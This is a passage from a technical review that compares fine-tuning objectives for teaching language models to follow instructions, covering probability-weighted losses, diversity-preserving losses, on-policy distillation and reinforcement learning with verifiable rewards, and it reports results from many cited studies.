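The datasets differed in source as well as length. The short solutions came from NuminaMath, which also supplied the training data for the main math experiments in the two earlier papers. Some of the advantage of −p may therefore come from errors or an unfamiliar style in that collection. Wu and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, when trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, scored 38.2% with their method and 29.2% with the standard loss. This seems to conflict with the newer result. One possible reason is that their usual evaluation cuts answers off at 4,096 tokens, which could penalize a model that has learned to write long ones.

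### When an instruction makes the right token unlikely

An unusual instruction can require a token to which the model would normally give a low probability. In one test, Goyal and colleagues ask for a phrase that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Suppose the model gives "heavy" a probability of 0.01 and "fonder" 0.97. The gradient of the standard loss pushes the score of "heavy" up by 0.99 and the score of "fonder" down by 0.97. If the loss is −p instead, where p is the probability of the correct token, both effects are a hundred times smaller.

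This could make learning much slower. In a simplified case with only these two words, where training adjusts their scores directly and both losses use the same small learning rate, −p would need about 19 times as many steps as the standard loss to raise "heavy" from 1% to 50%. Starting from 0.1%, it would need about 128 times as many.

Training with −p also weakens the incentive to read instructions. In the film-review example, where 2% of the instructions ask for the opposite sentiment, a model can ignore the instruction and always give the true sentiment. Its average p is then 0.98, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect compliance, so it achieves 96% of the possible improvement, up from 86% with the standard loss. As the model becomes confident in the true sentiment, the gradient from the exceptions also approaches 0, because it shrinks with the probability of their reference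 answers.

The same property protects a model against errors in its training data. Li, Qiu and colleagues changed a small share of the labels in OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and trained Qwen2.5-14B on it. Accuracy was 27.0% with the standard loss and 91.6% with −p. With the original labels, the standard loss was slightly better, at 95.0% against 93.4%. But if a training example instructs the model to pick a wrong option, as Farajidizaji and Raina's do, a model that ignores the instruction can't distinguish the reference answer from a wrong label, and −p would give less weight to both. This would be less of a problem for a model that already follows the instruction well enough to give the wrong option a fair probability.

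Dynamic Fine-Tuning may also make a model worse at following instructions about form. After this training, the tokens in the training responses that the model considered least likely were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Wu and colleagues compare this to a teacher who stresses substance over connecting words. That may be sensible for math, but a model must handle these tokens correctly to write a poem without commas or a text in which no word appears twice.

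Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) offer a useful way to see the problem in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*. They show that, at any given moment, a loss on the next token trains the model toward some target distribution Q. If gₖ is the rate at which the loss changes with the score of token k, and pₖ is that token's probability, then

Qₖ = pₖ − gₖ

For the standard loss, the target gives the reference token a probability of 1. For −p, it is a mixture of the reference and the model's own prediction:

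Q = p · (reference token) + (1 − p) · (model's prediction)

In the "heavy" example, the target probability of "heavy" is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%, while "fonder" keeps 96%. As p approaches 0, the target approaches the model's own prediction, so the model learns less and less from the token.

Xie and colleagues therefore change the second part of the mixture with a method called Target-SFT, which blends the model's prediction with that of a second model, the teacher. If the teacher gives "heavy" a probability of 90% and its prediction fully replaces the model's own in that part, the target for "heavy" rises to about 90%. They report that Target-SFT outperformed the alternatives in all ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset they tested. However, it can help with unusual instructions only if the teacher follows them.

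*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* draws a further distinction among unlikely tokens. In that paper, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a low probability can mean either that the model lacks some knowledge or that it confidently disagrees with the reference, which may then be an error. They write the pull on the reference token as

pᵅ · (1 − p)

where α = 0 gives the standard loss and α = 1 gives −p. Li, Qiu and colleagues had studied the same family of losses with a fixed α. The new method, Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT), adjusts α according to how concentrated the model's whole prediction is. When the model spreads its probability over many tokens, DEFT behaves like the standard loss, and when the model is confident, it behaves more like −p. Wang and colleagues report that it beat the standard loss in nearly all the domains they tested.

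DEFT should therefore help with unfamiliar subjects, where a model is unsure. With the request for "heavy", however, the model is confident that the next word is "fonder", so DEFT would treat the reference as a probable error and give it less weight. The model's confidence alone cannot show whether the reference is wrong or the instruction is unusual. To find out, a person or program would have to compare the reference with the instruction.

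Li, Qiu and colleagues ran the closest test of −p on general instruction following. They trained three Qwen2.5 base models on about 140,000 instruction examples, once with each loss, and compared the results using AlpacaEval's judge. The length-corrected win rate of −p was 41.0% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 49.6% for 7 billion and 57.5% for 14 billion. They conclude that −p becomes more suitable as the base model gets stronger. However, the smallest model's learning rate was 50 times the largest model's, and the batch sizes also differed, so the trend may not be due to model size alone.

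The −p loss could make odd requirements harder to learn even if it improved win rates or accuracy on math problems. IFEval and IFBench would test this better, especially if researchers trained the same base model on the same instructions with both losses. Farajidizaji and Raina's changed instructions would test it most directly, since they make the model's usual answer wrong.

### Leaving room for other answers

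The standard loss can also cause problems with tokens that the model already predicts well, because it keeps raising the reference token's probability toward 1 even when other tokens would be just as good. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example that training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely, even though "tea" is also acceptable. Other examples can correct this in a large and varied dataset, but instruction datasets often have only one response per request. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also attributes the narrowing of responses to the use of the standard loss on relatively small datasets.

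Li, Chen and colleagues propose an alternative called GEM, for game-theoretic entropy maximization. The simplest version pushes down only the most likely rival of the reference token and stops once the reference is the most likely token. The version they train with spreads the push over all the rivals, but unevenly. It replaces each probability pₖ in the standard update with

qₖ = pₖ^(1/β) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/β)

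where β is 0.7 in their experiments. Because 1/β is greater than 1, q exaggerates the differences between likely and unlikely tokens. The table shows how one step changes the scores of four tokens, before scaling by the learning rate, when the third is the reference.

| Objective | Token at 0.4 | Token at 0.3 | Reference at 0.2 | Token at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
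| GEM with β = 0.7 | −0.46 | −0.31 | +0.83 | −0.06 |
| Simplest version of GEM | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

GEM protects unlikely rivals and also weakens the pull on a reference token that is already likely. If the reference is at 0.9 and its only rival is at 0.1, the pull falls from 0.10 to 0.04. If the reference is "heavy" at 0.01 and "fonder" is at 0.97, the pull stays above 0.99. GEM therefore weakens the pull on tokens the model has mostly learned, whereas −p weakens it on tokens the model has yet to learn. GEM seems less likely to suppress what an unusual instruction requires.

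A more obvious way to preserve diversity is to add a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability, to the standard loss. When Li, Chen and colleagues tried this, the model began inserting nonsense tokens into its answers, because the bonus raised the probability of every unlikely token, including those that didn't fit the context.

Llama-3.1-8B models trained on about 61,000 examples with GEM and with the standard loss did about equally well on single answers, with win rates against GPT-4 of 24.9% and 24.5%. When a reward model picked the best of 32 answers, the GEM model's win rate was 3.1 points higher than the standard model's. In a programming test that allowed 100 attempts per problem, the GEM model solved 82.5% and the standard model 75.5%. GEM also preserved more of the base model's abilities, with an average drop of 0.3 points on six standard tests, compared with 1.5 points for the standard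 loss.

In one experiment, Yu and colleagues trained four models on medium-length solutions. All four had slightly higher average accuracy with the −p loss than with the standard loss. But when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was right, three of the four did better with the standard loss. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 69.6% of the problems with the standard loss and 62.5% with −p.

A wider range of answers helps when a program or judge can pick out one that meets the requirements, although it does not make any single answer more compliant. In the *Inverse IFEval* experiment, for example, the best of 32 responses usually followed the unconventional instruction. The range also matters for reinforcement learning, which can reward a compliant response only if the model sometimes writes one.

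## Does a model generalise better when it learns from its own attempts?

In on-policy training, a model writes its own responses and learns from feedback on them, instead of fitting reference responses. The best-known comparison found that reinforcement learning made a model better at following a changed rule, while further supervised training made it much worse. A later study eliminated most of that decline with the standard loss by varying the rule in the training prompts. On-policy training seems to have a different advantage, in that the model keeps more of its existing abilities.

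*On-Policy Distillation: Promise, Pitfalls, and Prospects*, a researcher's blog post, sorts training methods by who writes the text and how much feedback each response gets.

| Method | Who writes the responses | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | A person or another model | The reference token at every position |
| Reinforcement learning | The model in training | Usually one score for the whole response |
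| On-policy distillation | The model in training | A teacher model's probabilities at every position |

### A card game with a new rule

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to play a card game. The model must combine the values of four cards, using each once, into an equation that equals 24. The prompt states how to count the face cards. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10, and in the test they count as 11, 12 and 13. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, a correct answer is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 under the training rule and (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 under the test rule. A model that learned in training to ignore the stated rule will still count the king as 10.

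The team ran a similar test on street navigation. They trained the model to give compass directions such as "north", then tested it on giving relative ones such as "left".

Each comparison began with a model that had received some supervised training. One copy then received more supervised training, and the other received reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of card hands solved, or of navigation steps taken correctly, under the new rule.

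| Test | Shared starting point | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The navigation results are striking, but the card results are less so, because reinforcement learning added only about 3 points and the model still failed on most hands. The new card rule also changes two things at once, since the model must both read the rule and do arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training.

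The two methods differed in whether the model practised retrying, as well as in their objectives. Reinforcement learning included this practice, while the supervised examples showed only a single correct answer. At test time the model could try a hand up to five times, with a message from the checking program after each failure. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts, reinforcement learning raised the new-rule score by 5.99 points with ten attempts but by only 0.48 with one.

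The researchers also tried supervised examples that contained mistakes and the checker's messages. The score on the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorization comes from "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data". However, these examples all used the same rule, even though the attempts varied.

### Varying the rule

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 of the original training examples. It added one rule that counts every face card as 5 and another that counts every face card as 7. Both numbers are common in training, so these rules are a cleaner test of whether the model uses the rule in the prompt. Each cell gives the percentage of hands solved by Llama, then by Qwen.

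| Training | Old rule (10) | Face cards are 5 | Face cards are 7 | Face cards are 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, fixed rule, answers only | 71 / 61 | 0 / 23 | 0 / 25 | 0 / 6 |
| Supervised, varied rules, answers only | 82 / 78 | 64 / 71 | 72 / 70 | 6 / 7 |
| Supervised, fixed rule, with reasoning | 96 / 95 | 91 / 90 | 93 / 90 | 86 / 86 |
| Supervised, varied rules, with reasoning | 97 / 96 | 93 / 93 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 |
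| Reinforcement learning | 92 / 93 | 87 / 80 | 83 / 87 | 76 / 80 |

The first row shows the same failure. Lin and colleagues gave Llama prompts with a new rule but graded its answers by the old one. It scored 68%, almost the same as its 71% on ordinary prompts, so it was still counting every face card as 10. Early in supervised training, the models had mostly applied whatever rule the prompt stated, but they lost this ability as training went on.

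The instruction was redundant because the sentence about face cards was identical in every training example. Lin and colleagues made the sentence informative by training with several rules, such as one that counted all face cards as 8 and another that counted the jack as 7, the queen as 8 and the king as 9. With the same loss, accuracy under the two unseen rules rose to between 64% and 72%.

They found the same in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved none of the puzzles when the prompt renamed the commands as letters, numbers or symbols. Models trained on examples that each used four random words as commands, and explained them, solved 84% to 92% of the puzzles with the new names.

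Even with varied rules, though, accuracy on the original test stayed at 6% to 7%. The same models solved only 3% to 4% of hands that contained a number from 14 to 19, so the unfamiliar arithmetic was probably the obstacle. Examples with written-out reasoning largely removed that obstacle. But the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had learned each task by reinforcement learning, and the team kept only its correct responses. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed to the best supervised models' results.

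The two studies count against the claim that supervised training inherently leads to memorization. Both models learned to read a rule under the standard loss once the rule affected the answer. The studies provide less evidence about which objective is better with the same data. With a fixed rule and written-out reasoning, supervised training beat reinforcement learning on every card rule in the table. The Sokoban results were mixed. With symbols as commands, reinforcement learning did better for Qwen (55% against 22%) but worse for Llama (10% against 21%), which had not learned even the ordinary game well through reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues report no reinforcement learning with varied rules, and they chose the best version of each model by its average test score, which inflates the results for every method.

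The remedy is also easier to apply to a puzzle than to a chatbot, because a program can generate any number of card rules and the researchers knew which sentence would change. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also changes the training data, filtering the supervised examples to try to narrow the gap in vision-language models.

### Staying close to the original model

A model trained on a fixed rule seems to lose less of its ability to read the rule under reinforcement learning than under supervised training, even though reinforcement learning adds no incentive to read it: the reward is the same either way. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that this is because on-policy training finds a solution close to what the model already does.

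Suppose the right answer to a question is 12. The model writes "12" with probability 0.3, "The answer is 12" with 0.15, "Twelve" with 0.05 and something wrong with 0.5. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of all the distributions that are always right, this one is the closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(new ‖ original) = −log 0.5 = 0.69

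If the reference response is always "Twelve", the supervised loss is lowest when the model gives that word probability 1, which makes the divergence −log 0.05, or 3.00. Both models always answer correctly, but the second has changed far more. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the perfect solution closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent.

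The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math, chemistry questions and software tool use, with many settings each for reinforcement learning and supervised training. They measured its older abilities on six benchmarks, including IFEval. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the older abilities than supervised training did, especially after training on math. How far the model diverged from the original on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a much smaller experiment on classifying handwritten digits as odd or even, it explained 96%.

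In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised training, the model writes the text it learns from and also learns from bad responses. To separate these effects, the researchers trained the model only on its own correct answers. It forgot roughly as little as with full reinforcement learning. Training it on other models' right and wrong responses made it forget roughly as much as supervised training did. The source of the text therefore affected forgetting more than the negative examples did.

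Even so, the model does not have to write its own training text. Supervised training on answers from a reinforcement-trained model matched reinforcement learning. In the digit task, supervised training on labels designed to minimize the divergence outperformed reinforcement learning.

In *Learning to Adapt SFT Data for Better Reasoning Generalization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model to rewrite reference solutions. They rewarded correct answers and penalised words to which the original model assigned low probability. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on math solutions and tested it on arithmetic, logic and programming. Fine-tuning on the original solutions lowered its average score by 9.55 points, while fine-tuning on the rewritten ones raised it by 2.80. Direct reinforcement learning raised it by about 0.4.

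This account fits the card game, where the failure was partly a kind of forgetting. Lin and colleagues tested it more directly by adding a penalty to the supervised loss for moving the weights away from their original values. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved 48% to 67% of the Sokoban puzzles with renamed commands, up from zero, but its success with the ordinary commands fell from 92% to 77%. Varied prompts gave better results with both sets of commands, so keeping the weights close to their original values helps but does not replace informative data.

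Staying close to the starting model also preserves its flaws. When Chu and colleagues began with a navigation model that had trained too long on one set of directions, reinforcement learning could not restore its ability to use the other set. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal say they do not know why a larger divergence from the starting model on one task should damage performance on others, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

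### A teacher that scores every token

Reinforcement learning gives little information per attempt. If a response of 200 tokens earns a score of 0, the score does not indicate which tokens were at fault. On-policy distillation adds this information by using a second, usually stronger, model as a teacher. As Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) describe it in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, it works as follows:

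1. The model in training, called the student, receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's response. At each position, it computes how likely every possible next token is.
3. A training step moves the student's probabilities at those positions toward the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

If p is the student's distribution over the next token, q is the teacher's, and the student has written a response y with T tokens, the loss for that response is

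L = (1/T) Σₜ D( q(· | I, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | I, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The formula resembles the standard loss, but the student generates the text after the bar. Suppose the instruction is to translate "The small dog" into French in capital letters, and the student starts with "Le". Supervised training would continue from the reference's "LE", but here the teacher continues from the student's "Le" and can still assign a high probability to a next word in capitals.

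Developers can also reverse the divergence to D(p ‖ q). The forward version, above, penalizes the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might write. The reverse version penalizes it for writing what the teacher would not. Suppose that, for the first word, the student gives "Le" a probability of 0.9 and "LE" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. Under the reverse version, each word earns log(q/p) as a reward:

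"Le": log(0.05/0.9) = −2.89  
"LE": log(0.95/0.1) = +2.25

The student writes "Le" nine times in ten, so its average reward is −2.38. This average equals −D(p ‖ q), so raising it lowers the divergence.

Agarwal and colleagues compared on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on text it wrote itself, with distillation on fixed text. Both methods used the same starting students and the same teacher, a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, so the comparison isolates the effect of learning from one's own attempts better than comparing supervised learning with reinforcement learning does. Averaged over three student sizes, the gains from on-policy distillation were 2.1 times as large as those from standard distillation methods for summarisation, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic. In summarisation, a student trained on its own text with 5% of the prompts and no reference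 summaries did better than one trained on fixed text with the full dataset.

They also tried it on instruction tuning, with 5.36 million examples from 62 tasks, and report smaller improvements: 2 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and 1 point on MMLU. The reverse divergence worked much better than the forward one. They suggest this is because it makes the student concentrate on the main intent of the instruction. Neither benchmark tests that directly, since both score answers to questions rather than compliance with unusual requirements.

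The method became much better known after Thinking Machines published the blog post *On-Policy Distillation* in 2025. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a model reached 70% on AIME'24, a math competition, after 1,800 hours of GPU time, using roughly a tenth of the computation reinforcement learning needed. But the comparison assumes that a teacher model already exists, and some other kind of training had to produce it.

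A stronger teacher does not guarantee that the student will improve. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities the student has not already met in training. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog summary of another paper, reports that scoring only the tokens the student happened to write is brittle for long responses.

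### The same model as teacher and student

Some developers have no stronger model to use as a teacher, so *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student receives only the request. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, also receives a reference response and an instruction to write its own. The student answers, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's.

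The method relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the correct tool call in 42% of cases without a demonstration and in all cases with one. The teacher, which is the model with a demonstration in its prompt, also stayed closer to the original model than a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations did. Its divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for the fine-tuned model.

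For a response y, the implicit reward is

r(y) = log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)

where x is the request and c is the demonstration. This is the pointwise mutual information from the first section, with the demonstration in place of the instruction. It rewards whatever the demonstration makes more likely, and that includes some unwanted habits. Students sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." although they had seen no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly cured this.

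The table compares self-distillation with supervised fine-tuning. The first two rows are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tested on natural disasters that happened after its pretraining, and the third is for a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think.

| Test | Before training | Supervised | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters: every detail correct | 0% | 80% | 89% |
| Disasters: indirect questions | 0% | 80% | 98% |
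| Medical questions | 31.2% | 23.5% | 43.7% |

The medical training data had no written reasoning. Supervised training on it cut the average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and accuracy fell. Self-distillation shortened responses only to 4,180 tokens, because the teacher still reasoned in the model's usual way.

Self-distillation also preserved older abilities better than both supervised training and Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the method from the previous section that weights each token by its probability. To test whether on-policy training mattered, the team trained other students on a fixed set of responses from the same teacher. These students did better than ordinary supervised models but worse than students that learned from their own attempts.

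The benefits of self-distillation depend on the size of the model. On chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised training for a model with 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion. It takes about two and a half times as much computation as supervised training and four times as long. The team also had difficulty using it to turn an ordinary model into one that writes out its reasoning. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a closely related method in which the teacher sees the correct answer to a math problem.

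None of these experiments trained a model to follow unusual instructions, where staying close to the original model could be a handicap. One example is the saying that must end in "heavy" instead of "fonder". Suppose the model gives "heavy" a probability of 0.01 and "fonder" 0.99, while a teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes up the score of "heavy", on average, in one training step.

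| Objective | Upward push on "heavy" |
|---|---|
| Standard loss with "heavy" as the reference | 0.99 |
| Distillation, forward divergence | 0.89 |
| Distillation, reverse divergence | 0.067 |
| Reward of 1 for "heavy" and 0 for "fonder" | 0.0099 |

The last figure equals the push from the −p loss in the previous section. Many reinforcement learning methods strengthen the push by rescaling the reward, but a model that never writes "heavy" in practice has no success to learn from. Staying close to what the model already writes protects old abilities, but it can also make a new behavior slow to learn. The forward divergence can teach "heavy" even if the student never writes it. This may be one reason Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues got their best results with it, although their derivation uses the reverse divergence.

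### Why supervised training still comes first

Developers publish few details of their latest training recipes, but on-policy distillation appears in several accounts from 2026. It is the technical core of RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, on modern training after pretraining. VESSL AI's *How open models actually learn new abilities in 2026*, a company blog post and so a weaker source, describes a general shift toward it among open models. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) adds the method to a training framework, where developers can use a teacher alone or with rewards. In a first experiment, a Qwen3.5 model learned from a teacher to reason more briefly without losing performance.

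These methods usually follow supervised training rather than replace it. Agarwal and colleagues start from supervised students because the teacher's feedback is useful only if the student's responses are already adequate. Reinforcement learning has a similar requirement. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. If it succeeds once in ten, the chance is 57%. Supervised training can raise the success rate from the first level to the second with little compute.

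In the card game, every attempt by Chu and colleagues to apply reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised training first failed, because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program could not extract an answer. Lin and colleagues needed only ten steps of supervised training to get past this stage. However, Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek, which used a different base model, found that reinforcement learning could work without supervised training.

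In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) give a model ordinary text and reward it for reasoning its way to the next sentence, as judged by another model. This method needs no annotated answers, but the team still began with supervised training because the model first had to understand the request. The table gives accuracy on MMLU at each stage.

| Model | Base | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
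|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.2% | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.9% | 81.6% | 83.0% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so the Llama base model must have failed mostly because it didn't answer in the expected form. Supervised training fixed that. Reinforcement learning contributed more on harder tests; for example, it raised the Llama model's score on graduate-level science questions from 16.7% to 28.3%.

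The choice of supervised examples still matters after reinforcement learning. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained one copy of OLMo3-7B on varied solutions and another on similar ones, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. On types of problem absent from the supervised data, the share of problems solved within eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for the copy trained on varied solutions. This gap remained even though the reinforcement learning had included those types of problem for both copies.

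## What happens when a model is rewarded for meeting the instruction's requirements?

Most of the objectives discussed so far train a model to match a target, such as a reference response or a teacher's predictions. A more direct approach is to reward the model when its response does what the instruction asks. Models trained this way get much better at meeting requirements, including kinds that were not in their training. But their answers can get worse, because a response can meet every requirement the reward covers without answering the request.

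### Scoring the model's own attempts

Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, also trained models with such rewards. They added up to six requirements, such as a maximum number of sentences, to each request they took from Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data. The requirements came from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a new set of 29 types that does not overlap with IFBench. They used a list of conflicts to keep contradictory requirements out of the same prompt. A short program checks each requirement, so nobody had to write reference responses. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

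The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and each response earns a weighted sum of points for the requirements it meets. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compares the responses with one another. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. If response i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

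Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes every token of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithm also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and it usually penalizes the model for diverging from the model it started as.

Suppose a prompt asks for a poem about cheese that contains no commas and mentions the moon. The model writes four poems, and each can earn one point for having no commas and one for mentioning the moon. Their rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training therefore makes the last poem more likely and the first less likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether the poems are good or about cheese.

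If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. This is likely when the model rarely succeeds. For such cases, Huang and colleagues show the model its failed attempts with criticism, ask it for a better response, and add that response to the group if it succeeds. This raised Qwen3-4B's IFBench score from 23.7% before training to 37.7%, compared with 33.3% for ordinary GRPO.

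### What Tülu 3 gained and lost

The table shows the main results of Pyatkin and colleagues, in percent.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after preference optimisation | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B as released | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| First row, then rewards for requirements | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| First row, then rewards for requirements and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
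| Qwen2.5-7B base model, then rewards for requirements | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

(The paper's introduction gives the third row's IFBench score as 45.9%.) The training carried over to unfamiliar requirements. Tülu 3 met 7.0% of IFBench's requirements about word choice after preference optimisation and 48.1% after this training.

Training with up to five or six requirements per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts contain at most three and IFBench's at most two. The range of numbers used in the requirements also mattered. For example, a model trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40 did worse on limits between 1 and 20 than a model trained on that same range. Training on a wider range that included the test's range worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. So even within one type of requirement, what the model learned was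 partly specific to the values it had trained on.

The team also compared GRPO with DPO on the same 31,751 prompts.

| Starting point and test | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model, IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Preference-optimised model, IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Preference-optimised model, IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

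GRPO beat DPO by 9 to 10 points on familiar requirements but by only 1.3 to 3.4 points on unfamiliar ones. The objective wasn't the only difference between them, since DPO used responses written by five other models, while GRPO trained the model on its own responses. GRPO's 30.6% here is also far below the 44.6% in the first table, so something else in the full recipe, perhaps more prompts or longer training, improved performance on unfamiliar requirements more than the choice between the two methods did.

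Plain imitation can also achieve most of the improvement that reward-based training does. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on corrected responses to 3,798 IFTrain prompts and trained other copies on the same prompts with GRPO. Fine-tuning achieved 70% of GRPO's improvement on IFBench for the 4-billion-parameter model and 85% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on varied requirements, whichever method is used.

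The reward lowered Tülu 3's win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 21.3% (last column of the first table), while its scores on math, knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 2.3 points. The Qwen model had the highest IFBench score but almost never won a comparison. The reward isn't the only reason for its low win rate, because it had received no other training after pretraining, but it is a clear example of a model that meets the requirements and gives hardly any useful answers.

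Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adding a reward model's score for general quality. If a response met some requirements, it gained a point if its quality score was above a threshold and lost half a point if it was not. The win rate recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score fell to 30%, so most of the gain on unfamiliar requirements disappeared. This run sampled half as many responses per prompt, which may account for some of the difference.

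### Requirements that no program can check

Programs can check some requirements, such as the number of commas, but not others, such as whether a letter sounds friendly. In Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), *VERIF*, programs check length, format and keywords, while a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges everything else, such as style. The program's score is 1 if the response meets all the requirements that programs check and 0 otherwise. The judge's score works the same way for the rest, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

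Peng and colleagues built the training set by having a model list requirements that each existing response already met. Like hindsight relabelling, this avoids impossible combinations of requirements. The set has about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 requirements each. Training the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 on this set raised the share of IFEval prompts on which the model met every requirement from 68.4% to 84.5%.

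AlpacaEval's win rate also rose, from 7.9% to 22.0%. VERIF started before preference optimisation, when the win rate had plenty of room to rise, so this does not necessarily contradict Pyatkin and colleagues' apparently opposite result. The two final scores are also close, though not strictly comparable, since the two teams report different scores for the released Tülu 3. Removing the judge gives better evidence of its value. On CFBench, which tests many kinds of requirement, the model scored 63% before training, 72% after training with both kinds of check, and 59% after training with programs alone. However, the judge checked about 78% of the requirements, so the version trained without it also had much less to learn from.

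Scoring with QwQ-32B as the judge took about 180 seconds per batch on eight graphics processors, or 80% of the training time. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate QwQ-32B needed only one processor, and the model trained with this judge scored 80.0% on IFEval.

Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, turn each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. They first collect responses of varying quality, then have a large model list the ways a response could fail and weight each item by importance. The same large model scores responses on each item, with help from a program where possible. The model being trained writes two responses to a request, and the checklist scores determine which is better. The researchers then train the model on the pair with DPO instead of using the scores directly in reinforcement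 learning.

The table compares this method with other ways to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. FollowBench, like InFoBench, uses a judge to check whether responses meet the requirements. The AlpacaEval rates are corrected for length.

| Further training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 36.2 |
| Imitating the large model's responses | 64.1 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 33.3 |
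| DPO, large model as judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| DPO, Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 |
| DPO, checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 37.1 |

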